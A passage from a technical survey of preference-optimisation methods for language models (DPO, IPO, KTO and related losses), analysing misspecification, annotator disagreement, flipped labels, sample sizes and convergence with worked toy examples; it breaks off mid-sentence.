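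DPO can fail in a similar way when a reward function does generate the preferences but no policy in the class can represent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes this case geometrically. The true rewards of all m combinations of prompt and response form a point in m-dimensional space. The implicit rewards that a policy with d parameters can represent lie on a surface of at most d dimensions, and for a language model d is far smaller than m. DPO chooses the point on that surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, again weighting each pair of responses by its number of comparisons.

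If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs the annotators compared, even with unlimited clean labels.

Their example has three responses with scores equivalent to those of A, B and C. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ), so it can raise B relative to A only by lowering C. The labels correctly favour B over A, so if most comparisons are between these two, θ rises and C, the best response, becomes less likely. The results below assume β = 1 and unlimited clean labels.

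| Policy | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between A and B | 54% | 16% | 0.87 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between B and C | 19% | 50% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 1.42 |

In the two lopsided datasets, each of the other pairs makes up 5% of comparisons. Global coverage still holds, because no policy can give a response more than three times its reference probability. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. Flipping 20% of the labels keeps DPO closer to the reference policy, whether training lowers or raises the average score. The flips raise the average score from 0.87 to 0.91 when comparisons between A and B dominate, and lower it from 1.17 to 1.09 when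 all pairs are equally common.

Their repair, AuxDPO, uses the fact that RLHF with a large β ignores some changes to the reward. Adding an offset to each response's score leaves the RLHF policy essentially unchanged if the average of

offset × gradient of log π_ref(y|x)

over the reference policy's responses is zero. AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset its own offset, trains the offsets together with the policy, and penalises offsets that violate this condition. The offsets can then absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express.

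In the example, the condition allows any offset that is the same for B and C. With an offset of 1.5, the scores become −0.5 for B and 0.5 for C, which the policy can match exactly with θ = −0.5/β. This solution no longer depends on how often annotators compared each pair.

However, the guarantee holds only when β is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point. At β = 10, AuxDPO nearly matches RLHF (θ = −0.050 versus −0.053), but the average score rises only from 1.00 to 1.02. At β = 1, AuxDPO stops at θ = −0.5 while RLHF reaches −1.0, so AuxDPO's average score is 1.20, compared with 1.42 for RLHF. DPO does as well as AuxDPO in this case when 90% of comparisons are between B and C.

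Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on three language models and two benchmarks, training either on part of the benchmark or on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25% of the questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27% correctly with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO.

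These gains don't establish that misspecification was the cause. A language model has far more parameters than a typical dataset has responses, so the gradients on those responses are probably linearly independent. In that case, only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly, and the strength of the penalty determines how far the offsets can move from zero. The offsets may also have helped by compensating for wrong labels.

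### Pooling annotators who disagree

A population of annotators can violate Bradley-Terry even if each of them follows it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry annotators is not in general Bradley-Terry. They also show that DPO with unlimited pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to another one drawn from the dataset's distribution. (The ranking is by implicit reward, so it shows which responses gain most relative to the reference policy.)

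A Borda count depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In one of their examples, two equally common types of annotator have these scores:

| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average and wins a small majority of labels against each of the others, so there is no cycle. But the log-odds around the triangle of responses sum to 0.23 in absolute value rather than zero, so no reward function fits the preferences exactly. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank response 1 above response 2.

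Dong and colleagues study how such disagreements interact with a reward model's features. They split the excess loss into an embedding loss, which arises when the features do not distinguish between responses, and an agreement cost, which arises when no scores fit the preferences as represented by those features. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more cycles. The same split applies to DPO. In tests on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes and sushi, the total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

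Adding features to a model while keeping its old ones cannot raise the lowest total loss under exact fitting, because the model can ignore the new features. Any increase must come from something else, such as incomplete fitting.

Pooling labels from different annotators can mislead DPO even when triangle-curl is zero. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of annotator who judge summaries. The first type gives long summaries a score of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second reverses the scores for long and short. The third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1, yet medium summaries are preferred in 50.3% of labels against either alternative. The pooled log-odds sum to zero around the triangle, so a reward function fits the labels, but it ranks medium summaries first even though they have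 the lowest average score.

More anonymous labels cannot solve this. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from them. If each label comes with another from the same annotator, the DPO loss can be partly corrected. If every type of annotator labels every pair, there is a loss that converges to the right policy, but it can only use pairs on which all types agree.

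Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much pooling different users' preferences can reduce average satisfaction. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(b·(u(y) − u(y′))), where b sets how consistently users choose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio, across populations of users, of the highest achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility. The analysis takes one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited labels and a policy that can represent any distribution over responses.

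If each user labels only one pair, every method has a distortion of at least

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

When b = 5, users choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of cases. The bound is then 2.5, so for some populations no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average utility.

DPO and RLHF are equivalent in this setting. Without a limit on the KL divergence, their distortion is at least about b for large b, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in b, and if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, it can be unbounded at a fixed b. Nash learning from human feedback, which optimizes a policy's result against its strongest opponent within the KL limit, keeps the distortion at about b/2 in all these cases. It does this by using the pooled win rates without fitting a reward function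 to them.

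## What is known about IPO?

IPO's squared loss makes the effect of flipped labels easier to calculate than DPO's logistic loss does. IPO's best policy has a closed form, and flipping every label with the same probability multiplies all its margins by the same factor.

### A finite margin, and what flips do to it

Take one pair with unlimited labels, a share p of which favour y over y′. Each label for y pulls the margin h towards 1/(2τ), and each label for y′ pulls it towards −1/(2τ). The average loss is

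p·(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1−p)·(h + 1/(2τ))²,

which is smallest at the ideal margin

h = (2p−1)/(2τ).

Even unanimous labels can't push this beyond 1/(2τ).

Flipping each label with probability ε changes the recorded preference share from p to q = ε + (1−2ε)p, so 2q−1 = (1−2ε)(2p−1). This multiplies every ideal margin by 1−2ε, which has the same effect as raising τ to τ/(1−2ε). With p = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, the margin is 3.0 on clean labels. With 20% flips, q is 0.68 and the margin falls to 1.8, the same as with clean labels at τ = 0.167.

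Unlike DPO, which loses more on strong preferences, IPO keeps 60% of every margin at this flip rate. A developer who knows ε can therefore undo the shrinkage by lowering τ to 0.06. The correction that Chowdhury and colleagues designed for DPO leads to the same place. Writing a for 1/(2τ),

[(1−ε)(h−a)² − ε(h+a)²]/(1−2ε) = (h − a/(1−2ε))² + constant,

which is ordinary IPO with τ multiplied by 1−2ε. Someone who tunes τ against a reliable measure of quality may already be making this correction without estimating ε.

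With ω-uncertain labels, where mistakes concentrate on close pairs, the comparison between DPO and IPO reverses. Dividing β by ω fully corrects DPO, but no single τ corrects IPO, because the share of its margin that IPO keeps depends on the reward gap. With ω = 2, IPO keeps 53% of its margin at a gap of 1 and 86% at a gap of 5.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that IPO may fail to correct pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly. A smaller margin does the most harm on these pairs. A margin of 3.0 can reverse a wrong ranking when the reference policy makes the worse response up to 20 times as likely as the better one. With a margin of 1.8, the limit is 6 times.

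### From single pairs to whole policies

With several responses to a prompt, the margins have to add up, so each pair can't always have its own ideal. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive the optimal policy for this case:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/τ),

where the win rate w(y) is the probability that annotators prefer y to a response drawn from μ, the distribution that supplied both responses in each pair. The margin between two responses is the difference in their win rates divided by τ.

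Uniform flips multiply every difference in win rates by 1−2ε, so they scale all of IPO's margins by exactly that factor, whether or not a reward function fits the preferences. In the toy example with responses A, B and C, suppose the reference policy supplies the data and τ is 0.1. On clean labels, IPO's margins are 2.1 for B over A and 1.9 for C over B. With 20% flips, they fall to 1.3 and 1.1, and the policy's average score drops from 1.75 to 1.46.

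The rule also holds for a restricted policy class if multiplying all of a policy's margins by the same factor always keeps it in the class. Log-linear policies without a cap on their parameters meet this condition. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO reduces to linear regression for these policies. The solution is linear in the labels, so on average flips multiply the distance from the reference parameters by 1−2ε, even if no policy in the class can reproduce the preferences. Gradient descent from the reference policy is also linear in the labels, so the same factor applies if training stops early.

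Textbook regression theory then gives a sample size. Once τ has been corrected, random variation in the labels moves the fitted margins on the training pairs by a root-mean-square amount of at most

√(d/n) / (2τ(1−2ε)).

For d = 10 and τ = 0.1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 25,000 clean labels, or 69,000 if 20% of labels are flipped. The formula has no curvature constant c, so it avoids the exponential growth in DPO's bounds. But it measures distance from the best fit in the class, and a statement about reward would again need coverage.

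A cap on the parameters can stop the noisy margins from being 0.6 times the clean ones. If no margin may exceed 2, the clean ideal of 3.0 is cut to 2 but the noisy ideal of 1.8 is unchanged, so the ratio is 0.9. There may also be no setting of a language model's parameters that multiplies every margin of the fully trained model by 0.6.

Uneven noise breaks the scaling for any class, because each pair's preference gap shrinks by its own factor. Suppose 55% of people prefer response J to K, 80% prefer K to L and 83% prefer J to L, which is consistent with Bradley-Terry. If the three responses are equally common and τ = 0.1, J's margin over K is 0.43. If noise flips 30% of the labels comparing J with L and no others, J still wins 63% of those labels, so every majority is correct, but J's margin over K becomes −0.23. DPO would also reverse J and K, since it too ranks responses by their win rates.

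### Curvature, coverage and the reference policy

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a bound that covers DPO, IPO and several related losses. They compare the learned policy π with a benchmark π_b, the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once. When the excess loss is small, and leaving constants aside,

KL(π_b ‖ π) ≤ √(C × excess loss / curvature).

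With high curvature around the benchmark, a low excess loss implies small errors in the fitted scores on the dataset's responses. The coverage constant C limits how much larger the squared errors can be on the benchmark's responses, and the last step of the proof converts these errors into a KL divergence. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the excess loss typically shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many labels.

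IPO's advantage is that its squared loss has the same curvature at every margin, unlike a logistic loss. However, it relies on a less plausible assumption about preferences. For the benchmark to exist, p − ½ must be proportional to a difference in scores. The toy example violates this assumption because 2p − 1 is 0.46 for B over A and 0.46 for C over B, so it should be 0.92 for C over A, but it is 0.76. Agarwal and colleagues accept that Bradley-Terry is more realistic, and they also prove a version of their result that needs only an approximate fit.

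Their theorem does not include a flip rate. It still applies to flipped labels if the benchmark exists, but the benchmark is then the policy that fits the noisy labels. Preferences that are linear in scores stay linear when labels are flipped uniformly with probability ε, so IPO's benchmark still exists, with its margins multiplied by 1−2ε, provided that the policy class contains it.

To test the theory, they trained a T5 language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used logistic and squared losses, each with and without the reference policy, and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the resulting summaries with the starting model's. Both logistic versions peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared-loss versions improved at a similar rate but kept their gains.

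| Loss | Reference policy | Average final margin | Estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | no | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | no | 4.9 | 2.0 |

At the β of 0.1 used for the logistic loss, a margin of 73 means a predicted preference of 99.9%, which is far more certain than human labels on summaries can justify. If coverage and excess loss are equal, the curvatures in the table make the bound about 55 times larger for the logistic loss than for the squared loss. The logistic versions improved just as quickly as IPO before they collapsed, so IPO's advantage in the experiment was mostly in long training runs, and early stopping would have avoided much of the damage.

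Dropping the reference policy made results slightly but consistently worse under the squared loss. The effect under the logistic loss is less clear. The two logistic versions did about equally well against the starting model. When they were compared directly, the version without the reference policy was slightly ahead early on and far behind after about 5,000 steps, but by then both were producing bad summaries.

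The theory explains this disadvantage only indirectly, because the reference policy appears in the benchmark's definition but not in the bound. With DPO and Bradley-Terry preferences, the benchmark is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Without the reference policy, the benchmark's probabilities depend on the scores alone, so the policy class has to contain a quite different policy. The benchmark then has no term that raises the probability of text the starting model would write.

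### Does the IMDb result conflict with this?

In the IMDb test with 40% of labels flipped, IPO scored slightly below both DPO and cDPO. The closed-form solution suggests that IPO scored lower than DPO because it moved less towards the responses with higher rewards. Flipping 40% of labels shrinks each of IPO's ideal margins to a fifth of its noise-free value. The true preferences in this test are unanimous, so if τ and β were both 0.1, the ideal margin would be 1.0 for IPO and 4.1 for DPO.

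The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the summarisation experiment added no flips and ran long enough for DPO to collapse, while the IMDb test used heavy noise and ran for only 1,000 steps. Retuning τ at each flip rate would show whether excessive regularisation fully explains IPO's deficit. At 40% flips, restoring the clean margins requires cutting τ to a fifth of its value, which also multiplies the random error in the fitted margins by five.

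### When no reward fits, the sample matters

IPO's objective makes sense even if preferences form a cycle. If A, B and C in the earlier cycle are equally common in the data, they have the same win rate, so IPO stays at the reference policy.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's expected loss has a unique minimiser if μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. The loss is quadratic in the policy's logits (its scores before normalisation), and it is flat only in the direction that raises all logits equally, which doesn't change the policy. If the reference policy can produce a response that μ never produces, infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

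They also report an example with four responses and partly cyclic preferences. At τ = 0.1, IPO favours the response that beats all the others, while DPO favours one that beats a single rival 99% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, minimising the expected loss would make both methods rank the first response above the second, because with unlimited labels both rank by win rate, and the win rates are 69% and 50%. The difference is probably due to uneven sampling or unfinished training.

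As with DPO, IPO's ranking of responses can depend on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose 55% of labels prefer X to Y, 55% prefer X to Z, and 95% prefer Y to Z. IPO then raises X's probability more than Y's only if Z makes up less than a ninth of the sampled responses. If Z is more common, Y's larger margin over Z outweighs its narrow loss to X. Flipping labels at a uniform rate doesn't change this threshold, because it scales all the preference differences equally.

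*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. With a uniform reference policy, no fixed μ guarantees that IPO will rank a response first whenever it beats every other. For any given set of preferences with such a response, some μ makes IPO rank it first, but choosing that μ requires knowing the preferences. In some cases where majority preferences form a consistent ranking, changing μ can put the best response in any position except last.

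IPO preserves the ranking under every μ if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when J beats K and K beats L, J beats L by at least the larger of those two margins. All Bradley-Terry preferences have this property, and uniform flips preserve it. The uneven flips in the J, K and L example break it, because J's lead over L drops below K's lead over L.

Even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, sampling changes the size of IPO's margins, though it doesn't affect DPO's if the policy class can represent the reward. In the toy example with τ = 0.1, IPO's margin for C over B is 1.5 if nearly all the sampled responses are A, and 2.3 if nearly all are B or C. Chen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, sampling more of the better responses widens the gaps between them and so makes the policy's responses less varied.

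### Training on the policy's own responses

Developers often repeat preference training, using responses from the latest policy and sometimes updating the reference policy as well. Chen and colleagues analyse this loop for IPO. Let λ be the share of responses that come from the current policy, and α the weight of the current policy in the reference policy, which is a geometric mixture of the current policy and a fixed one. For a three-way cycle in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a, the policy oscillates without settling if

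α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

With majorities of two thirds, τ = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 0.5, the left side is 1.18. If 20% of labels flip, it drops to 0.58 and the loop becomes stable near its fixed point, because flips act like a larger τ. For general preferences, the loop converges to a single policy if

α + λN/(2τ) < 1,

where N is the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) of the matrix of preference probabilities minus ½. In the same cycle N is 0.29, so with λ = 0.5 the guarantee holds for α below 0.28.

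When preferences are strictly ordered and the reference policy is always the latest policy (α = 1), small advantages accumulate until the top response has all the probability. Chen and colleagues simulated the loop with preferences built from the HelpSteer dataset, with four responses per prompt, and saw both oscillation and this collapse increase with α and λ/τ. They iterated the closed-form solution and did not train language models.

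Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, identify what a version with a fixed reference policy aims at. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy and has them labelled during training. Its loss is stationary when

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(w_π(y)/τ),

where w_π(y) is y's win rate against π itself. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium: in a game where two policies compete for annotators' preference and each pays a KL penalty, neither can gain by changing. They also prove that the expected gradient equals the update from self-play in this game. Online DPO generally has different stationary points.

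In the X, Y and Z example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, offline IPO trained on data where the three responses are equally common gives X a probability of 26%, Y 71% and Z 4%. The equilibrium gives X 54%, Y 41% and Z 5%. As the policy produces Z less often, being preferred to Z matters less, and X becomes more likely than Y.

A description of the stationary point doesn't prove that training reaches it. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, prove optimisation convergence for a modified online IPO. EGPO first takes a trial step against the current policy, then goes back and takes the real step against the policy that the trial produced. For a tabular policy with |Y| responses and a step size η of at most 1/(τ+2|Y|+1), the expected KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most

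(starting divergence)·(1−ητ)^T + 4s²·log(3|Y|)/τ,

where s measures the random error in each estimated win rate. The bound applies to the final policy, so nobody has to average over earlier ones. With ten responses and τ = 0.1, shrinking the first term by a factor of a million takes about 2,900 steps. Bringing the second down to 0.01 takes about 3,400 labels per response for each half-step if every win rate is an average of separate labels, or some 200 million labels over the whole run. The theorem guarantees fast convergence in steps but says little for economy in labels.

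In an experiment with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy in 77% of comparisons, while ordinary online IPO did so in 73%. Another language model supplied the preference labels, and the experiment added no flipped labels.

Too little exploration can also limit online training. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study INPO, a related iterative method with a squared loss on pairs. They construct a case with τ = 0.01 in which INPO has at least a 50% chance of staying a constant distance from equilibrium until it has drawn about 9 billion samples. They then add a policy that targets poorly covered opponents, which removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ.

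None of these proofs for offline, iterated or online IPO models flipped labels. Im and Li's theorem about early training does, and it covers IPO, but it bounds only how often the policy ranks responses correctly. The random errors in EGPO's analysis average to zero, whereas flips shift every win rate towards one half. EGPO's theorem still applies if the recorded preference probabilities replace the true ones, because it requires only that the probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to one. If each label is flipped with probability ε, EGPO converges at the same guaranteed rate for a given τ, but to the equilibrium that clean labels would give at τ/(1−2ε).

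Without the KL penalty, flipping labels at the same rate for every pair doesn't move the equilibrium. Flip rates that differ between pairs can move it when preferences are cyclic, but a response that beats every other response still beats them all if every pair's flip rate is below 50%. In the J, K and L example, the equilibrium without the penalty is still to answer J every time, although offline IPO switches to favouring K.

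## What is known about KTO?

KTO learns from single responses labeled good or bad, so unlike DPO and IPO, it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that it also handles noisy labels better than DPO. There is some support for this, because under one simple kind of noise KTO's average training step keeps its direction and only gets shorter. But nobody seems to have published a theorem on how many labels KTO needs or whether its training converges.

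### What one label does

Let s = β(u − z₀) be a response's score, where u is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability and z₀ is the reference point. Each training step raises the log-probability of responses labelled good and lowers that of responses labelled bad. Apart from the constants β, λ_D and λ_U, each response's weight in the gradient is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)). This weight is largest at s = 0 and shrinks as s moves away from 0 in either direction, whereas DPO's weight shrinks only when the policy agrees with the label.

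| Distance on the wrong side of the label | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.98 |

(DPO's distance is the log-odds between two responses, while KTO's is one response's score.)

The reference point is meant to stop the policy from improving its scores by indiscriminately raising the probability of good responses. If training does this, the KL divergence also rises and the scores do not change. Sampling from the policy to measure that divergence is slow, so KTO estimates it from a batch.

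The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight on good examples is 1 to 1.5 times the total on bad ones. In one experiment they discarded 90% of the good examples and set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. Llama-7B trained this way still outperformed the same model trained with DPO.

### Does saturation filter out wrong labels?

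Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient tends to zero as its score goes to plus or minus infinity, if the gradient of log π(y|x) stays bounded. They suggest that a response marked good but with a very low score may well be mislabelled, so KTO avoids fitting noise by ignoring such responses. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are merely hard to learn, and so underfit.

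KTO's weight for an example depends only on the example's score, so it can't distinguish a mislabelled response from a correct but unusual one. Both get a weight of 0.018 at a score of −4. If an example's score changes only through its own gradient, KTO needs about 13 times as much training as DPO to bring it from −4 back to zero.

Saturation also doesn't reduce the weight of flipped labels at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy and every score is zero. A response reaches a score of −4 only after training on other examples has lowered its score. At the usual β of 0.1, its log-ratio has to be 40 below the reference point, so every token in a 100-token response would have to become about a third less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data if KTO underfits. Halving β would move this response's score to −2 and raise its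 weight to 0.10, whether its label is right or wrong.

### Uniform flips shrink the gradient

When both weights equal 1, the losses for marking the same response good and bad are 1 − σ(s) and σ(s). These always add up to 1, so KTO satisfies the symmetric-loss condition. Flipping each mark with probability ε therefore multiplies the expected loss by 1−2ε and adds a constant, so the expected gradient is 1−2ε times the clean one. The batch estimate of z₀ doesn't use the marks, so flips don't affect it at a given policy. With 20% flips, the average step is 60% as long and points the same way. Plain gradient descent on the expected loss would follow the same path if the developer divided the step size by 0.6. Optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale steps by the size of recent gradients, may undo part of the slowdown without that change.

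The random error in each step does not shrink with the signal. For a response that 80% of careful annotators would approve, 7 clean labels reduce the standard error of the average push to half the push. If 20% of the labels are flipped, it takes 27. DPO needs the same 3.8-fold increase on a pair with an 80% preference.

Unequal weights break the symmetry. If a share a of clean marks on a response is good, the net push on it after flips is proportional to

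(1−2ε)·[aλ_D − (1−a)λ_U] + ε(λ_D − λ_U).

The last term pushes every response in the data in the same direction, regardless of quality. With λ_D = 13.33 and λ_U = 1, KTO makes a response more likely if more than 7% of its labels are good. If 10% of labels flip, a response that every careful annotator would reject gets 10% good labels, so training makes it more likely. A developer who recalculated λ_D from the flipped counts would get about 6.4. Training would then make the bad response less likely, but with only a quarter of the push it should have.

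Equal flip rates are also harder to justify for single marks than for pairs. Random ordering evens out the error rates for pairs, but a single mark has no order to randomise. A noise model for KTO should therefore have separate rates for good responses marked bad and bad responses marked good, like the model Qu and colleagues use for pairs. If annotators mark 40% of good responses bad but only 5% of bad ones good, a response that 80% of them should approve gets 49% good marks. KTO then lowers its probability slightly, even with equal weights.

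### Contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues' main theorem about disagreement covers one prompt with two possible responses, a and b, where a share p > ½ of labels favours a. With equal weights and the reference point held fixed during each step, every expected KTO update makes a more likely relative to b. They contrast this with DPO, whose optimal policy can still favour b if the reference policy favours it strongly enough.

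The contrast is between a single KTO step and the end of DPO training. DPO's first step also favours the majority response, but DPO stops at a finite margin. In the KTO proof, the gradient favours the majority response, a, at every policy, so exact gradient descent keeps moving towards giving a all the probability. KTO therefore converges on this tiny problem, and to the same policy whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Flipping labels uniformly at a rate below 50% only slows convergence. Whether this outcome is better than DPO's depends on whether the developer wants a 51% majority to decide every answer.

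They also say that KTO implicitly ignores intransitive data. In the earlier three-way cycle, each response is labelled good in half of its comparisons if all pairs are equally common. The expected push is then zero, and KTO stays at the reference policy. DPO and IPO also stay there on the same data, so this gives KTO no advantage.

Another theorem in the KTO paper shows that two rewards can imply the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same optimal policy but different human values, defined as σ(β(r − z₀)). The paper gives this as a reason why a method can fit preferences well without satisfying people. The proof adds a constant to every reward and depends on holding the reference point z₀ fixed. However, the paper defines z₀ as an average reward, so it would shift by the same constant and the human values would stay the same.

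### What the loss is aiming at

Like the sigmoid loss for pairs, KTO's loss is lowest at an infinite score, even if only 80% of the marks on a response are good. *PIPA* (2025) explains this by proving that KTO maximises the average probability of the recorded mark. Maximum likelihood, which DPO uses for pairs, instead maximises the average log-probability, which would give σ(s) = 0.8 in this example. Standard results on the consistency of maximum likelihood therefore don't apply to KTO.

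*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the lowest possible KTO loss, assuming unlimited data and scores that can take any value. If the loss is the average over good examples plus the average over bad ones, its minimum is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two groups. The ideal score is plus infinity for examples more common among the good ones and minus infinity for all others.

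In the toy example, responses A, B and C have true scores of 0, 1 and 2. If the reference policy supplies the pairs, and each winner is labelled good and each loser bad, then A is labelled good 35% of the time, B 57% and C 76%. The minimum loss is 0.71, or 0.83 when 20% of the labels are flipped. The ideal scores are the same for B and C, although C is better.

No policy can reach those scores, because its probabilities must add up to one. With a separate parameter for each response, β = 0.1 and z₀ equal to the exact KL divergence, the KTO update has only one stable fixed point, which gives A no probability, B 29% and C 71%, for an average true score of 1.71. Uniform flips don't move this point, whereas 20% flips lower IPO's average from 1.75 to 1.46 on the same data. However, the split between B and C depends on how often each appears in the data as well as on its quality.

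### Where a convergence proof runs into trouble

DPO's loss is convex for log-linear policies because the normalising constant cancels between the two responses. KTO scores one response at a time, so the constant stays. Even if it cancelled, KTO's loss would not be convex, because it is S-shaped, convex on one side of zero and concave on the other. Gradient descent can also make slow progress at the flat ends of the curve.

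Because KTO holds z₀ fixed in the gradient, a KTO step can raise the KTO loss. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 1%, 80% of labels favour it, and β = 1. With z₀ equal to the exact KL divergence, the total loss on the two responses starts at 1 and falls to 0.50 when the better response's probability reaches about 60%. Further updates keep raising that probability, and the loss climbs back towards 0.70 as the probability approaches 100%. The usual proof of optimisation convergence relies on every small enough step lowering the loss, so it can't work here without changes.

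Estimating the reference point from a batch adds error. If the mismatched responses behaved like draws from the reference policy, their average log-ratio would be −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. For the optimal policy in the first toy example, that average is −0.33. KTO replaces it with zero, but the true reference point is 0.32. Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases the estimate upward when batches are small and noisy. At β = 0.1, an estimate that is 5 too high hardly changes the weight of an example near zero, but it cuts the weight of one at −2 by a third. Because all examples in a small batch share the estimate, the average of many batch gradients also differs from the gradient on the full dataset.

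### Theory for other methods with single labels

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) uses the same kind of data as KTO but replaces the saturating loss with a logistic one. On a good response with implicit reward r_w and a bad one with r_l, the combined loss is

−log σ(r_w − δ) − log σ(δ − r_l),

where δ is a shift. For any δ, this is at least the DPO loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), because σ(a)σ(b) is never more than σ(a+b). *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses this to argue that training on single marks implicitly minimises the DPO loss, provided that the prompts of good and bad examples come from the same distribution. To tighten the bound, BCO sets δ to the average implicit reward of good and bad examples, as *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes.

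DPO's guarantees don't extend to a loss that is an upper bound on DPO's, because the two losses have different minimisers. In the toy example with unlimited clean labels, BCO's ideal reward gaps are 0.88 and 0.87, while DPO's are both 1. Unlike KTO, BCO has finite targets, but flipped labels distort them. With 20% of labels flipped, BCO's gaps fall to 0.52 and 0.48.

Raheja and Pochhi's theorem derives DPO, IPO and SLiC from a general objective that is a function of the margin between two responses. They also describe KTO as a special case of this objective, but the theorem does not derive it, so results for DPO and IPO may not carry over to KTO.

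How much data a learner needs with one training response per prompt is also an open problem in inference-time alignment, where the learner picks the best of several sampled responses instead of changing the policy. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) assumes several training responses per prompt and only conjectures that the same measure of difficulty applies with one.

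### Has anyone tested KTO on flipped labels?

The claim that KTO is "more robust than DPO to noise" appears in practical guides such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but controlled evidence for it is hard to find. Recent experiments with deliberately flipped labels mostly compare other methods. Luo et al. and *CompassDPO* (2026) test DPO variants with up to 30% of labels flipped, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tests SimPO variants with 10% and 20% flipped.

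Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on ordinary datasets. After training on UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of GSM8K's maths problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% with only one response per prompt. In a separate comparison, human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's 73% of the time, against 62% for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute such results partly to noise and contradictions in the data, but they didn't vary the amount of noise.

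In their tests, replacing KTO's saturating loss with a logistic one cut the GSM8K score by 11.0 points and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, by 9.4. This fits the idea that ignoring labels the model fits badly helps. But a linear loss, which also satisfies the symmetric-loss condition, cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 6.1, so tolerance of flipped labels can't be the whole explanation for KTO's results.

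### What a proof would need

The estimation step is the easy part. KTO's loss on a label lies between 0 and 1 when the weights are 1, so a textbook argument works for a finite class of policies Π and independent labels. If training found the policy with the lowest loss on n noisy labels, then with probability 1−δ its expected clean loss would be within Δ of the best in the class once

n ≥ 2·log(2|Π|/δ) / (Δ²(1−2ε)²).

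If the logarithm is 13 and Δ is 0.1, this takes 2,600 clean labels, or about 7,200 with 20% flips. There is no curvature constant, and z₀ may be either a constant or each policy's exact KL divergence. But KTO's updates don't reliably find that policy, and a low KTO loss doesn't by itself mean good responses. To cover KTO as people use it, a proof would also have to

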